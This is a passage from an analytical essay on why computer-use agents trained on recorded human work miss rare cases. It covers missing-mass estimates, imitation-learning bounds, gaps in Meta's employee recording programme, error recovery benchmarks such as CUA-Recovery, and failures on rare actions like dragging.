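Suppose the clerk's work follows this law with α = 2. The most common kind of invoice then makes up 61% of the work, and the 35th most common makes up about 1 invoice in 2,000. A log of 10,000 invoices will contain about 138 kinds, of which 69 occur once, and the missing mass is about 0.69%. Recording a million invoices, a hundred times as many, would reduce the missing mass only tenfold, to about 0.07%.

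Zou and colleagues also consider an agent that needs at least m examples of a kind of case before it learns that kind. The exponent stays the same, but N records reach only as far into the tail as N/m records would if one example were enough. An agent that needs ten examples would therefore get about as far into the tail with 100,000 invoices as one that needs a single example would with 10,000.

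A power law does make the missing mass easier to estimate. So many rare kinds contribute that the chance errors average out, and the Good–Turing estimate's relative error shrinks towards zero as the log grows. Ben-Hamou and colleagues also show how to predict what further recording would add. If K is the number of kinds seen, K₁ is the number seen exactly once, and r is the ratio K₁/K, then doubling the log should reveal about K₁ · (2ʳ − 1)/r new kinds. For the log with 138 kinds, r is 0.5, so the next 10,000 invoices should reveal about 57 new kinds.

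### What missing cases do to a cloned agent

The missing mass also limits how well any agent can learn from demonstrations alone. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) study tasks with H steps and a finite number |S| of possible situations, or states. The agent receives N trajectories from an expert and cannot practise. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 that the agent never sees, so the total reward for a task is at most H. In the simplest version, the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step.

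A cloned policy can copy the expert exactly wherever the data show what the expert did. It makes mistakes only in states that never appeared at that step, and their combined probability is the missing mass. On average, a state with probability p adds p(1 − p)ᴺ to it. Common states add almost nothing because they nearly always appear in the data, and extremely rare states add little because they hardly ever come up. The largest contribution comes from a state with probability 1/(N + 1), and it is just under 0.37/N. Rajaraman and colleagues use a slightly looser constant and add up the contributions of all the states:

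average probability of a mistake per step ≤ (4/9) · |S|/N

With 10,000 records, the example of 100 kinds of exception, each occurring in 1 in 10,000 invoices, is almost exactly this worst case. If the agent makes one decision per invoice, the bound is 0.44% and the actual missing mass is 0.37%.

In a longer task, one mistake can cost the agent the reward for every later step as well, so the bound on the total loss contains H twice:

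J(expert) − E[J(clone)] ≲ min{H, |S|H²/N}

Here J is a policy's expected total reward, E averages over the logs the expert might have produced, and ≲ means the formula leaves out a constant factor. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a similar bound, with an extra factor of log N, for experts that sometimes choose different actions in the same state.

They also show that no learning method can do better in general. They construct a task with one common state and |S| − 2 rare ones, each with probability 1/(N + 1). The expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a new random state, while any other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. When the agent reaches a rare state that is missing from its data, it can only guess the expert's action. For any learning method, there is a task of this form where the expected loss is at least a constant times min{H, |S|H²/N}.

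This limit applies even if the agent can practise for N attempts and ask the expert what to do at each state it reaches. A wrong action takes the agent to the dead end, where it can learn nothing more, so it learns most by following the expert throughout. That gives it the same data as N demonstrations. An agent that knows in advance how the software responds to every action can do better on long tasks, but its loss can still be as high as a constant times |S|H/N.

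The bound's numerical value is of little use for real office software. For 20,000 invoices of 20 steps each, |S|H²/N exceeds the maximum possible loss H once there are more than 1,000 states, and a computer screen can show far more than that. The theory treats every state as unrelated to the others, but a neural network usually handles similar screens in similar ways. The result is more relevant to kinds of case so different that examples of one don't help with another.

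### Costs that the guarantee leaves out

The reward limit of 1 per step hides the difference between cheap and expensive mistakes. Suppose each mishandled exception costs $5 for 99 of the 100 kinds and $20,000 for the remaining kind, forged invoices. Each kind has the same 37% chance of being absent from a log of 10,000. If the agent mishandles every kind it has not seen, the 99 cheap kinds together cost an average of about two cents per invoice, and forgeries cost about 74 cents. Forgeries therefore cause about 40 times as much expected damage as all the other kinds combined, though they add no more to the missing mass than any one of them.

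A developer could apply the theorem to these costs by setting the maximum loss at 20,000 dollars. The bound for a single decision would still be correct, but it would allow an average loss of about 89 dollars per invoice because it would count every missing kind as a forgery. The company would need 4,000 times as many records to lower the bound to what it would be if every mistake cost five dollars.

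The 74 cents is also an average over many possible logs, while the company has only one. Forgeries cost nothing if that log contains a forged invoice and the agent learns from it, but if it contains none, they cost an average of two dollars per invoice, or 20,000 dollars per 10,000 invoices. Rajaraman and colleagues also give a bound that holds with high probability for a single log, but it limits the total probability of the missing states without identifying them.

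Both bounds assume that the agent's cases come from the same source as the expert's. Fraud may violate this assumption, because forgers who discovered that the agent never telephones would have good reason to send more forged invoices.

### The case for much larger collections

Collecting far more data is the natural way to capture more rare cases. A case that came up once in 1,000 hours would occur about 11,000 times in a collection as large as Standard Intelligence's 11 million hours of video. Pooling records from many firms can also fill gaps that are due to chance. If one invoice in 2,000 involves changed bank details and 500 firms each record 2,000 invoices, each firm has a 37% chance of having no example, but the combined million invoices will contain about 500.

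Larger models also learn more from the rare cases in the same collection. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented tasks. One task was to compare two symbols according to a hidden order, and the other was to add them in a system where totals wrap around, like hours on a clock. The examples appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better than smaller ones did, and could also apply what they had learned to pairs of symbols withheld from training.

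Huang and colleagues trace the difference to how well a model retains a rare example. In a small model, updates from common material undo what the model learned from the rare task before it sees the next rare example. A larger model has enough capacity to learn the common material thoroughly. That material then causes only weak updates, so learning from the rare examples can accumulate. In one test, they kept the total number of rare examples the same but presented them in larger groups spaced further apart. The models learned the task less well as the gaps grew.

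These results are encouraging for cases that the log contains but the agent might learn badly. They are less informative about cases with only a handful of examples. A full training run had about 50,000 batches, so even the rarest setting supplied roughly 5,000 examples, compared with the clerk's ten. Huang and colleagues did not test extreme frequencies or the largest models. They suggest that increasing a task's frequency may be more efficient than enlarging the model.

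Evidence on factual knowledge shows a similar pattern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews work in which each tenfold increase in model size raised accuracy on rare facts by roughly the same amount. It also cites findings that language models remain unreliable on less popular facts. If a kind of case is absent from the data, even a larger model can't learn it from that data. In Zou and colleagues' theory, the scarcest of model size, data and computation determines the loss, so adding more of the other two helps little.

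The best argument for collecting more records is that an agent can apply what it learns from one case to similar ones, which the theories of Zou and colleagues and of Rajaraman and colleagues both rule out by assumption. An agent might never have seen a supplier change its bank details. But if it has seen clerks telephone employees who asked for their wages to go to a new account, it could learn to confirm any change in where money goes. A large and varied collection contains many such similar cases, so the missing mass may overstate how often the agent will not know what to do.

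How much additional data helps depends on where it comes from. In research on self-driving cars, *Dash2Sim* (2026) observes that planning systems learn from fleets of instrumented cars in a small number of cities, and that these logs cover rare situations poorly. It argues that progress increasingly comes from new sources, such as ordinary dashcam video, rather than from collecting more of the same data. In robotics, Parekh and colleagues point out that large datasets may not improve a policy unless someone selects from them by hand. OpenVLA, a robot control model, performed better after its developers greatly reduced the share of one large dataset, DROID, in its training data.

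Even a very large pool may contain no examples of a particular firm's exceptions. Suppose one company requires a second signature on invoices from a certain subsidiary, which make up 1 in 2,000 of its invoices. If it joins the pool of 500 firms, the other 499 contribute no examples of this rule. The expected number of examples is still one, but their share of the data falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in a million. Clerks at the other firms may even approve similar invoices with a single signature, and an agent that cannot tell which company it is working for would learn to do the same.

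An agent can also learn the wrong response from similar cases. A supplier's new postal address and its new account number may appear on almost identical screens, each with one changed field. If addresses change much more often than bank accounts, and clerks simply accept new addresses, an agent that has never seen an account change may accept the new account number too. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes a comparable effect in language models, where popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge and the rate of false answers rises with the popularity of the competing fact.

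## What do records of competent work leave out?

A longer log makes it less likely that a rare case is missing by chance, but only if the recorder can capture that kind of case. The company may switch the recorder off for certain work, or the reason for an action may never appear on a screen. A skilled clerk also seldom gets into the kinds of trouble that an agent will have to get out of. Recording a million more invoices in the same way would not fill these gaps.

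### Limits on what the company records

Suppose a fraction pₖ of the work belongs to kind k, and the recorder captures a fraction qₖ of those cases. The share of kind k in the log is then

qₖ · pₖ / Σⱼ qⱼ · pⱼ

where the sum covers all kinds of case. If the recorder captured every kind equally well, the fractions q would cancel and the log would match the work. But suppose the clerk may pause the recorder when there is sensitive information on her screen. She pauses it for 5% of ordinary invoices and for 60% of those with changed bank details, because she has to open the supplier's bank letter. Changed details then make up about 1 in 4,750 recorded invoices instead of 1 in 2,000, and a log of 20,000 contains about four examples instead of ten.

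If she always pauses for these invoices, q is zero and a log of any length contains none of them. The Good–Turing estimate would not reveal the gap, because it uses only the kinds of case in the log. As the log grows, the estimate approaches the missing mass of the recorded work, which can be much smaller than the missing mass of the whole job.

Meta's Model Capability Initiative, a programme for recording its US staff that it announced to employees in April 2026, had several limits of this sort. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* reports that the software ran only on a pre-approved list of work applications and websites, such as Gmail, Google Chat and the programming tool VS Code, and did not cover employees' phones. TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* reports that it captured what was on the screen but did not read files or attachments. If a clerk received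 an invoice with an attached letter about new bank details, a recorder like this would capture the letter only if the clerk had it open when the software took one of its occasional screenshots.

Meta's recordings left out whole offices too, because privacy law and worker protections prevented it from running the recording programme in Europe, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. A company with the same restriction would have no recordings of how its European staff handle local tax rules or payment methods. People may also change what they do on a recorded machine. When employees raised concerns about Gmail, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, suggested they might avoid checking personal email on their work computers.

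At first, Meta employees could not opt out of the recording. In June, Meta let them pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to an internal memo described by Toohey (2026) in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Meta halted the programme later that month because a fault in internal permissions, not an outside attack, had exposed data, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*. The data included private conversations.

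The programme was still suspended in mid-September 2026. Meta had not permanently cancelled it and indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). If it becomes optional, the data will depend on which employees volunteer as well as on what they record.

It is unclear what Meta gained from the data. A manager said in July that the company had not used it to train its latest models, while Bosworth told staff that it had been more useful than expected, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*. No published source has shown how the list of applications, the pauses or the exemptions affected how many exceptions the data contained. Meta's stated aim was to teach models everyday skills such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard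 shortcuts. Employees do these things all day, so losing a few half-hours of sensitive work would hardly affect that training.

Records could leave out many or few exceptions, depending on the kind. Workers have no reason to pause recording for an invoice in an unusual currency, but they do for bank details, legal disputes and complaints, where mistakes are often expensive.

Pausing the recorder partway through a task can do more harm than pausing it for the whole task. Suppose a clerk opens an invoice, sees a new account number and pauses the recorder. She checks the bank letter, calls the supplier, starts the recorder again and approves the payment. The log shows a new account number followed by an approval, and an agent trained on it would learn to skip the check. A developer could remove this misleading example by discarding every trajectory that contains a pause, but the agent would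 then have no example of how to handle a new account number.

### Cleaning that removes unusual sequences

Rare cases that reach the log may still be lost when the log is prepared for use. The clearest evidence comes from *process mining*, a field that uses event logs to reconstruct how an organisation works. An event log is a list of steps with times, such as "invoice received", "amount entered" and "payment approved". Business software usually keeps one anyway. Process miners turn the log into a model of the process, often a diagram of which steps can follow which.

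Unusual sequences make these models worse. *Discovering Relaxed Sound Workflow Nets using Integer Linear Programming* (2017) studies a method that derives mathematical constraints from the log and searches for a model that satisfies them. The constraints cover every sequence in the log and every partial sequence that begins one. Accommodating a few exceptional sequences may require a model so permissive that it also allows many sequences that never occurred, which process miners call a loss of precision. The paper proposes deleting the constraints that come from infrequent behaviour, so the finished model no longer allows everything that people did.

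A simpler approach is to delete rare steps before building the model, on the grounds that a few occurrences give too little evidence of how a step relates to the others. *Discovering More Precise Process Models from Event Logs* (2017) describes this as the usual practice and notes that one popular tool has a slider for it. But the paper argues that some frequent steps do more damage. These "chaotic" activities can occur at almost any point, which obscures the order of the other steps. The paper's method removes them instead, so the resulting model leaves them out. Calls from suppliers might well count as chaotic, since they can come at any time.

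Both kinds of filter are reasonable for an analyst who wants a readable diagram of the normal process, but they would be dangerous for preparing training data because they select by frequency or regularity and ignore consequences. Suppose the software logs a step called "supplier verified by telephone", which appears in ten of the clerk's 20,000 invoices. A filter that removes steps found in fewer than 0.1% of invoices would delete all ten instances. The invoices would stay in the log, but they would show a new account number followed directly by an approval, so deleting the rare step can turn a correctly handled exception into a faulty example of routine work.

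Neither paper involved training an agent, so they show how process miners treat rare behaviour, not how agent developers do. But developers also clean their data. Wang and colleagues, for example, skip steps that a language model judges wrong or redundant. When the clerk opens last month's invoice to compare account numbers, nothing changes in the payment system, so a model could easily mistake that step for a redundant one.

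Other developers keep only trajectories without errors. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares seven earlier training sets for computer-use agents and finds that four contain only perfect trajectories. A perfect trajectory can still show an exception if the person handled it correctly and finished the task, but sometimes the correct response is to leave the task unfinished.

### Cues and reasons off the screen

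When a clerk decides not to make a payment, the log contains almost no trace of the decision. She opens the invoice, looks at it for a minute, closes it and opens the next one. The log would look the same if a colleague had interrupted her. The training loss has a term for each action she took but none for the payment she decided against, so the agent has to infer her decision from what she did instead.

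The task description can further hide a decision to withhold a payment. If the recorded goal was "pay this invoice", the trajectory looks like a failure, and a filter that keeps only completed tasks will remove it. If a language model writes the goal afterwards, it may label the task "review an invoice". The trajectory then counts as a success, but the agent learns from it how to review invoices, not when to withhold a payment.

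If the clerk's telephone call to the supplier is not recorded, as in the first section, the log shows the payment but not the answer that justified it. Suppose a log of 20,000 invoices includes ten with changed bank details, nine genuine and one forged. The log then shows nine payments to new accounts and one invoice that the clerk left unpaid. An agent that fits these records perfectly and takes the most likely action pays all ten, including the forgery. With a log a hundred times as long, the agent would estimate the same proportions more precisely and still pay every such invoice.

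Recording the telephone line could fill that gap, but the clerk may also know things she learned long before the task began. If a colleague tells her over lunch that a supplier is in a dispute with the company, she may hold back its invoices for a month. Even a complete recording of her work on those invoices would not include the conversation.

Filling these gaps requires a different kind of record. The company could ask the clerk for a reason whenever she closes an invoice without paying it, or combine the screen recording with the telephone log and the payment system's list of invoices on hold. Exceptions are rare, so giving reasons would take little of her time. Her answers would vary in quality, though. A busy clerk may choose the first reason on the list, and the agent can learn from "supplier query" that something was wrong, but not what she noticed.

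### How small errors can compound

Records of skilled work contain few examples of what to do after a mistake. A clerk who has paid invoices for ten years rarely opens the wrong supplier's account and starts entering an amount. An agent that does so may then see screens unlike any in the records it learned from, and this distribution shift can lead to further mistakes.

A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a task has T steps, and the agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it has made none so far. In the worst case, it never finds its way back, so every step after the first mistake is wrong too. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and that mistake spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps, including step t itself. Adding this up over all the steps gives

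expected number of wrong steps ≤ ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

For long tasks, the limit on the number of wrong steps grows with the square of the task's length. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, an agent that never recovers from an error averages 0.21 wrong steps in a 20-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, which is about 90 times as many in a task ten times as long. An agent that always recovered at once would average 0.02 wrong steps in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

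Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the extra cost of a cloned policy is at most proportional to εT², where ε is the error rate and T is the task length. The bound by Rajaraman and colleagues in the previous section also contains T², for a similar reason, but it starts from the number of unseen states instead of an error rate.

Later theory narrows the claim. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that the error rate itself can depend on the length of the task. If one network chooses the action at every step, N recorded tasks of T steps each give it N · T examples to learn from. Its error rate per step can then fall to about C/(N · T), where C measures how large a family of possible policies the training has to choose from. The probability of at least one mistake in the whole task is at most T times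 that, or C/N, and the length has cancelled out. If a task can never lose more than an amount R, then, leaving out constant factors,

expected loss ≤ R · C/N

If the agent can lose one unit at each step, the total possible loss R equals the task length T, and the agent's loss grows in proportion to T, not to its square. If R is the same for long and short tasks, the length makes no difference.

This result requires that the family of policies include one that acts as the expert does, and that the expert always act the same way in the same situation. Foster and colleagues also cover experts who vary, but the loss then generally falls more slowly as N grows. If the agent has to learn each step separately, C grows with T, and the loss bound again grows with the square of T. The formula also still contains R, which for the clerk's agent is the 20,000 dollars that a forged invoice can cost. So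 a long task does not by itself make behaviour cloning fail, but the theory does not guarantee that an agent will recover once it has gone wrong.

### Labelling the situations the agent reaches

The most direct remedy is to find out where the agent goes wrong and ask the expert what to do there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) turned this idea into an algorithm called *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation. Developers first train a policy on the expert's demonstrations. They then let that policy attempt the task and record every situation it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes. The expert says what she would have done in each. Developers add her answers to the original demonstrations, train a new policy on the combined data, and repeat the process. At the end, they keep the policy that performs best in a test.

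In the early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions so that a poor policy does not spend the whole attempt off course. The agent trains on the expert's choices, not its own. If it opened the wrong supplier's account, the label for the next screen is the action the expert would choose there, such as clicking "Back". Her labels also help counter causal confusion, because they contradict a false cue on the screens where the agent followed it.

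The guarantee for DAgger replaces one factor of T with a number u, making the extra loss roughly proportional to u · T · ε. The error rate in the situations the agent itself reaches is ε, and u is the most loss one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Opening the wrong account adds a click or two, so u is small and the errors do not compound. For a payment to a forger, u is 20,000 dollars, because even a perfect clerk may be unable to get the money back.

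DAgger is harder to use in an accounts department than in a simulated game. The agent has to practise in a copy of the payment system where its actions have no real effects, and the clerk has to label a series of odd screens without having done the work that led to them. She also can't phone a supplier about an invoice that exists only in the copy, so if her decision depends on the supplier's answer, someone has to invent it.

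The method also does little to teach the agent about rare invoices unless someone adds them to the practice set. It finds situations that the agent's own actions create, but it doesn't make rare invoices more common. In 1,000 practice attempts on invoices arriving at their usual rates, there is a 61% chance that none will have changed bank details. The clerk could then correct every misclick without ever having a chance to demonstrate the telephone check.

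### How agents handle their own mistakes

Ordinary recordings might already teach some recovery, because people make mistakes too. Kayne McGladrey, a security specialist whom TechTarget interviewed about Meta's programme, expects human data to help models correct errors and deal with surprises such as a window that moves. But people and agents seem to make different mistakes. Hu and colleagues labelled a sample of 100 human demonstrations from AgentNet. They estimate that 84.3% of the errors were slips of execution, such as misclicks, typing errors and wrong menus, which became visible within a step. A person who knows the goal can usually see and fix such a slip straight away.

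In one study of computer-use agents, only 19.1% of failures began with an execution error. Another 57.3% began with a planning or perception error, and the rest began with the agent stopping too early or running out of steps. One agent counted nine award categories in a document that listed ten, so it ordered nine trophies. Each click was correct, and nothing on the order page showed that the number was wrong.

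Hu and colleagues built CUA-Recovery to test whether agents can recover from such errors. These are the agents' own mistakes, a different kind of rare situation from an unusual invoice that arrives from outside. The tasks run on a simulation of an office worker's computer with 17 web applications, including email, banking and shopping. The researchers joined short tasks into long ones, with the result of each short task becoming an input to the next. They also computed the correct value at every stage, which let them trace a wrong result back to its origin.

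The test set uses 619 failed attempts at 100 tasks by six agents: GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K3, EvoCUA-32B, OpenCUA-72B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The researchers found the *root cause* of each failure, which is the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task. They repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes and replayed the attempt to a point 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause. This gave 2,250 erroneous states, which human annotators checked. In each test, an agent resumed one of its own failed attempts from one of these states, with no warning that anything was wrong, and had up to 100 more steps to complete the task.

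The agents usually missed the error. The highest rate of awareness was 44.0%, for Claude Opus 4.8 when it took control five steps after the root cause, and no other agent reached 33% at any point. The agents completed the task even less often, although one success in three attempts was enough to count. The highest completion rate was 25.5%, for GPT 5.5 when it took control 20 steps after the root cause. These two peaks are uncertain because only 139 of the 2,250 states came from Claude Opus 4.8 and 69 from GPT 5.5, an average of about 23 and 12 states per takeover point.

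Skill at ordinary tasks did not guarantee that an agent would notice its errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the original short tasks within three attempts from a clean start, but noticed at most 18.5% of its own errors. OpenCUA-72B completed only 5.1% of those tasks and noticed up to 26.1%.

Recovery is difficult partly because errors take time to show up. In 78.1% of the failures where the error eventually became evident, it did so at least three steps after the root cause, and the median delay was 17 steps. In 60.0% of them, the first clear evidence came at the last step. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so by then they often could no longer see the screen where the mistake happened.

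Noticing the problem helped only a little. Averaged over the six agents, individual attempts succeeded 15.6% of the time when the agent recognised the error and 12.2% when it did not. Many agents described a problem and then left the wrong data in place, or corrected one part and missed its consequences elsewhere. A language model judged whether an agent had recognised the error, using only the first three pieces of reasoning the agent wrote after taking over, so an agent that noticed later would not be counted as having recognised it.

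The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 recoveries from separate tasks. To produce these, they gave the model hints about what had gone wrong and let it try to finish the task. If it could not, a stronger model stepped in. They kept only continuations that passed an automatic check of the final result, and removed the hints before training. Like DAgger, this adds correct behaviour in situations that agents reach, but a program judges what is correct instead of an expert.

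For comparison, they trained a second copy of the model on an equal amount of text from successful attempts at the same tasks. The table gives averages over the six takeover points. A task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Extra training | Noticed the inherited error | Completed the inherited task | Completed a short task from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
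| Successful attempts | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

Training on successful attempts raised awareness by less than four percentage points, while training on recoveries raised it by more than 15. This is the most direct evidence that agents learn little about repairing their own mistakes from records of faultless work, even when the records come from the same tasks. Training on recoveries also helped with tasks started from scratch, probably because agents make mistakes in those too. On Odysseys, a set of web tasks outside the training environment, the completion rate rose from 24.1% to 34.9%. But the trained model still failed to complete about 98% of the tasks it took over after an error, so it learned to notice trouble much better than it learned to repair it.

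The agents may already know more about recovery than they show. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested agents on OSWorld and on a similar set of Windows tasks. Giving the agents an explicit recovery procedure raised their success at recovering more than tenfold, and the paper concludes that the ability is latent. This fits the low awareness in CUA-Recovery, where nothing prompted the agents to look back. Developers may therefore be able to get some of the missing behaviour by changing how they run an agent, without recording anything new. This approach works only if the agent can still return to an earlier state. An agent that has typed in a forged account number can go back and correct it, but once the bank has sent the money, returning to the earlier screen does not undo the payment.

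## Do computer-use agents fail more often on rare cases?

Computer-use agents do worse at unusual actions and in unusual situations, but few studies establish whether those were also rare in the agent's training data. Low scores on exceptions also need to be compared with scores on routine work, because agents fail at that too. In *OS-Marathon* (2026), a test of long, repetitive desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 11.53% of the tasks and people completed 82.62%. Two small agents built for computer use, OpenCUA-7B and UI-TARS-7B, completed none. Agents like these might mishandle an invoice with changed bank details for reasons unrelated to how rare such invoices are.

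### Clicking, dragging and drawing

The most direct evidence concerns rare actions. In *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and several universities, gave GPT-5.4 nearly 200 office, web and game tasks on a virtual Windows computer. They examined every failure except those caused by the test equipment. In the work tasks, the main source of error was *action grounding*, finding the right point on the screen for an action the agent has already chosen. Complex actions such as dragging and drawing failed far more often than single clicks.

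They describe a long tail of complex actions that are rare but cause a disproportionate share of failed tasks, and they suspect that training data contain too few examples of them. This is plausible because most actions in AgentNet are clicks, and most earlier grounding datasets pair buttons and fields with a single click. But OpenAI has not published GPT-5.4's training data, so outsiders can't count the drag actions in it.

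To measure the weakness, Zhang and colleagues built by hand a set of 206 test items called CUActSpot. In one item, the agent must drag a video's progress bar to about 10 minutes and 15 seconds. In others, it must select a passage of text or trace an object in a photograph. A click requires one point on the screen, a drag two and a drawing several. A correct answer has a point in every required region, in the right order where order matters. Some items also have forbidden regions, so an agent can't succeed by clicking everywhere. Three people who had not written the items tried them, and the researchers removed any that people could not complete.

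The table gives success rates in per cent. The first column of scores comes from ScreenSpot-Pro, a widely used test of single clicks in professional software, and the others come from CUActSpot.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | Buttons and fields | Text | Tables | Shapes | Photographs | CUActSpot average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5 | 73.7 | 43.8 | 87.5 | 65.6 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.9 | 68.8 | 39.1 | 52.4 | 52.5 |
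| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 42.6 | 42.1 | 28.1 | 34.4 | 14.1 | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct | 71.1 | 23.7 | 15.6 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 15.4 |

GUI-Owl has the best score for single clicks and the worst for everything else, so skill at this common action does not carry over to the others. On OSWorld, which tests whole tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 44.1% of tasks when it both planned each step and located the targets, but only 37.7% when GUI-Owl located the targets. OpenCUA-32B, which learned from demonstrations of complete tasks, did much better on CUActSpot. The researchers suggest this is because developers who aim at complete tasks tend to collect more varied data.

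### Rarity or difficulty?

Dragging may be harder than clicking no matter how many examples an agent has seen. If an agent places each point correctly 90% of the time, it will succeed at 90% of clicks, 81% of drags, which have two points, and 35% of ten-point outlines. An agent with equal practice at all three would therefore still fail least on clicks and most on outlines, as GPT-5.4 does.

Human performance is a partial check on how hard the tasks are. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 long tasks across desktop computers, phones and the web. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average success rate, 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. Three models beat people on Linux, but the best success rates were only 41.7% on iOS and 54.2% on macOS. People succeeded on about 75% and 80% of the tasks on those systems, so the tasks were not unusually hard for them.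 The OSWorld benchmark runs mainly on Linux, so agents may have had more practice there. But a phone's picker wheels may also be easier to operate with a finger than through an agent's commands, and the developers of the leading models do not disclose how many iOS recordings they used.

The same action can also be harder for one model than for another. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) measures how often each type of action moves a task forward. Claude models scored at least 89.2% for keyboard actions and 84.1% for scrolling, while no other model reached 80% for either. The difficulty of scrolling can't by itself explain that gap, but the Claude models may be more capable overall.

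A proper test would train copies of one model on different numbers of drags and keep everything else the same. In their training runs, Zhang and colleagues found that adding more examples of one kind of target soon stopped helping, while adding a wider variety of targets continued to help. A lack of variety may therefore be as much of a problem as a lack of examples.

Rare actions also differ from rare cases. Each step of the clerk's telephone check is easy, but noticing that an invoice needs the check is hard. CUActSpot's instructions specify exactly what to do, so a perfect score would not show that the agent would notice when an invoice needs checking.

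Newer models may fail for other reasons. *CUAWright* (2026) analyses failures on OSWorld 2.0, a newer edition of the test. GPT-5.5 most often failed because it misread the task (19.4%), while GPT-5.6 Sol most often produced results that looked correct but were imprecise (19.0%). Unchecked assumptions accounted for about 5.8% for each model. An agent that assumed a new account number was genuine without checking it would make this kind of error. GPT-5.6 Sol also worked entirely through the command line in 30 of 105 tasks, so trouble with dragging may matter less as agents learn to avoid the mouse.

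### When further training makes an agent worse

Training on recordings can lower an agent's success even at ordinary tasks. In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), from NVIDIA and the University of Washington, started with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which completed 26.3% of OSWorld tasks. After one pass of training on AgentNet's human demonstrations, its success rate fell to between 8% and 10%. Training the same model on ProCUA, their own set of 93,000 computer-generated trajectories, raised its success rate to 45.0%.

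Wang and colleagues, who developed AgentNet, had found instead that training on demonstrations improved performance. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 9.8% of OSWorld tasks after training on 7,000 demonstrations and 18.5% after training on about 27,000. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 3.9% before it was trained to become OpenCUA-32B, and 34.8% afterward.

The models had different starting points, though. The Qwen models could do very little on a desktop before this training, while UI-TARS had already learned computer use from other data. A demonstration that helps a weak agent can still teach a better one worse habits. Wang and colleagues also mixed in general data, such as mathematics, instruction following and questions about images, which made up 30% of the mix for some models and 60% for OpenCUA-7B. They had more demonstrations from Ubuntu, the version of Linux that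 OSWorld uses, than the roughly 5,000 they released. About four fifths of the public dataset comes from Windows and macOS.

Jung and colleagues attribute the drop to a narrow range of tasks, a lack of complex work across several applications, and annotator errors. When they later compare the two datasets, they instead cite ProCUA's longer trajectories, its applications being closer to those in OSWorld, and its lower share of clicks (41% of actions, compared with 63% in AgentNet). They did not test these causes separately, and some of their figures weaken these explanations. Of the ProCUA trajectories they profiled, 73.9% also use a single application. The median trajectory has 19 actions in ProCUA and 17 in AgentNet, so most of the difference in average length comes from a minority of very long tasks.

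The ProCUA run started at 11.7%, below the original model's 26.3%, and then improved. This suggests that adapting to new data disrupted the agent at first, whatever the data contained. The final ProCUA figure comes after about 4,800 training steps, compared with 750 for AgentNet. But the ProCUA run had already returned to the original model's level after about as many steps as the AgentNet run, so the extra training can't explain the whole difference.

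ProCUA also had an advantage in this test. Some of its tasks started from OSWorld's own example desktops, and a strong model, Kimi-K2.5, wrote and demonstrated the tasks. Its score of 45.0% therefore doesn't show how human and generated demonstrations compare in general.

### Does pretrained knowledge of exceptions survive?

Given the AgentNet result, training on a work log might weaken what a large model already knows about invoice fraud, or at least stop the agent from acting on that knowledge. OSWorld's tasks test ordinary computer skills, so they can't show whether this happens.

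In the clearest example of this kind of loss, which again involves the mouse, extra training on a common action weakened other skills the model already had. Zhang and colleagues took their small model Phi-Ground-Any-4B, which had learned to click, drag and draw from generated examples, and trained it further on common applications using only clicks. Its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 26.3% to 41.5%, and it improved on CUActSpot's buttons and fields. But its CUActSpot scores fell from 34.4% to 18.8% for text and from 33.3% to 19.0% for photographs. Its average over all of CUActSpot fell from 44.4% to 36.5%, more than the fluctuation of about three points that they normally saw during training.

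An agent can also become less likely to stop when it should. *ZeroGUI* (2025) trained an earlier version of UI-TARS on automatically generated tasks. Its success rate rose by 4.5 percentage points on the OSWorld tasks that an agent can complete, but by only 2.5 points on the full set. Since the great majority of OSWorld tasks are possible, these figures imply that the agent got worse at recognising the impossible ones. Adding impossible tasks to the training data greatly reduced the problem. This is closer to the clerk's situation, because an agent trained only on invoices it should pay may become less likely to leave one unpaid.

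Such losses are not inevitable. *UI-Mate* (2026) reports that computer-use training raised a Qwen model's success rate from 7.48% to 28.57% on tasks involving several applications, and from 12.94% to 32.84% on tasks that require long memory. Wang and colleagues found that mixing general text unrelated to computer use into the training data slightly improved their agent.
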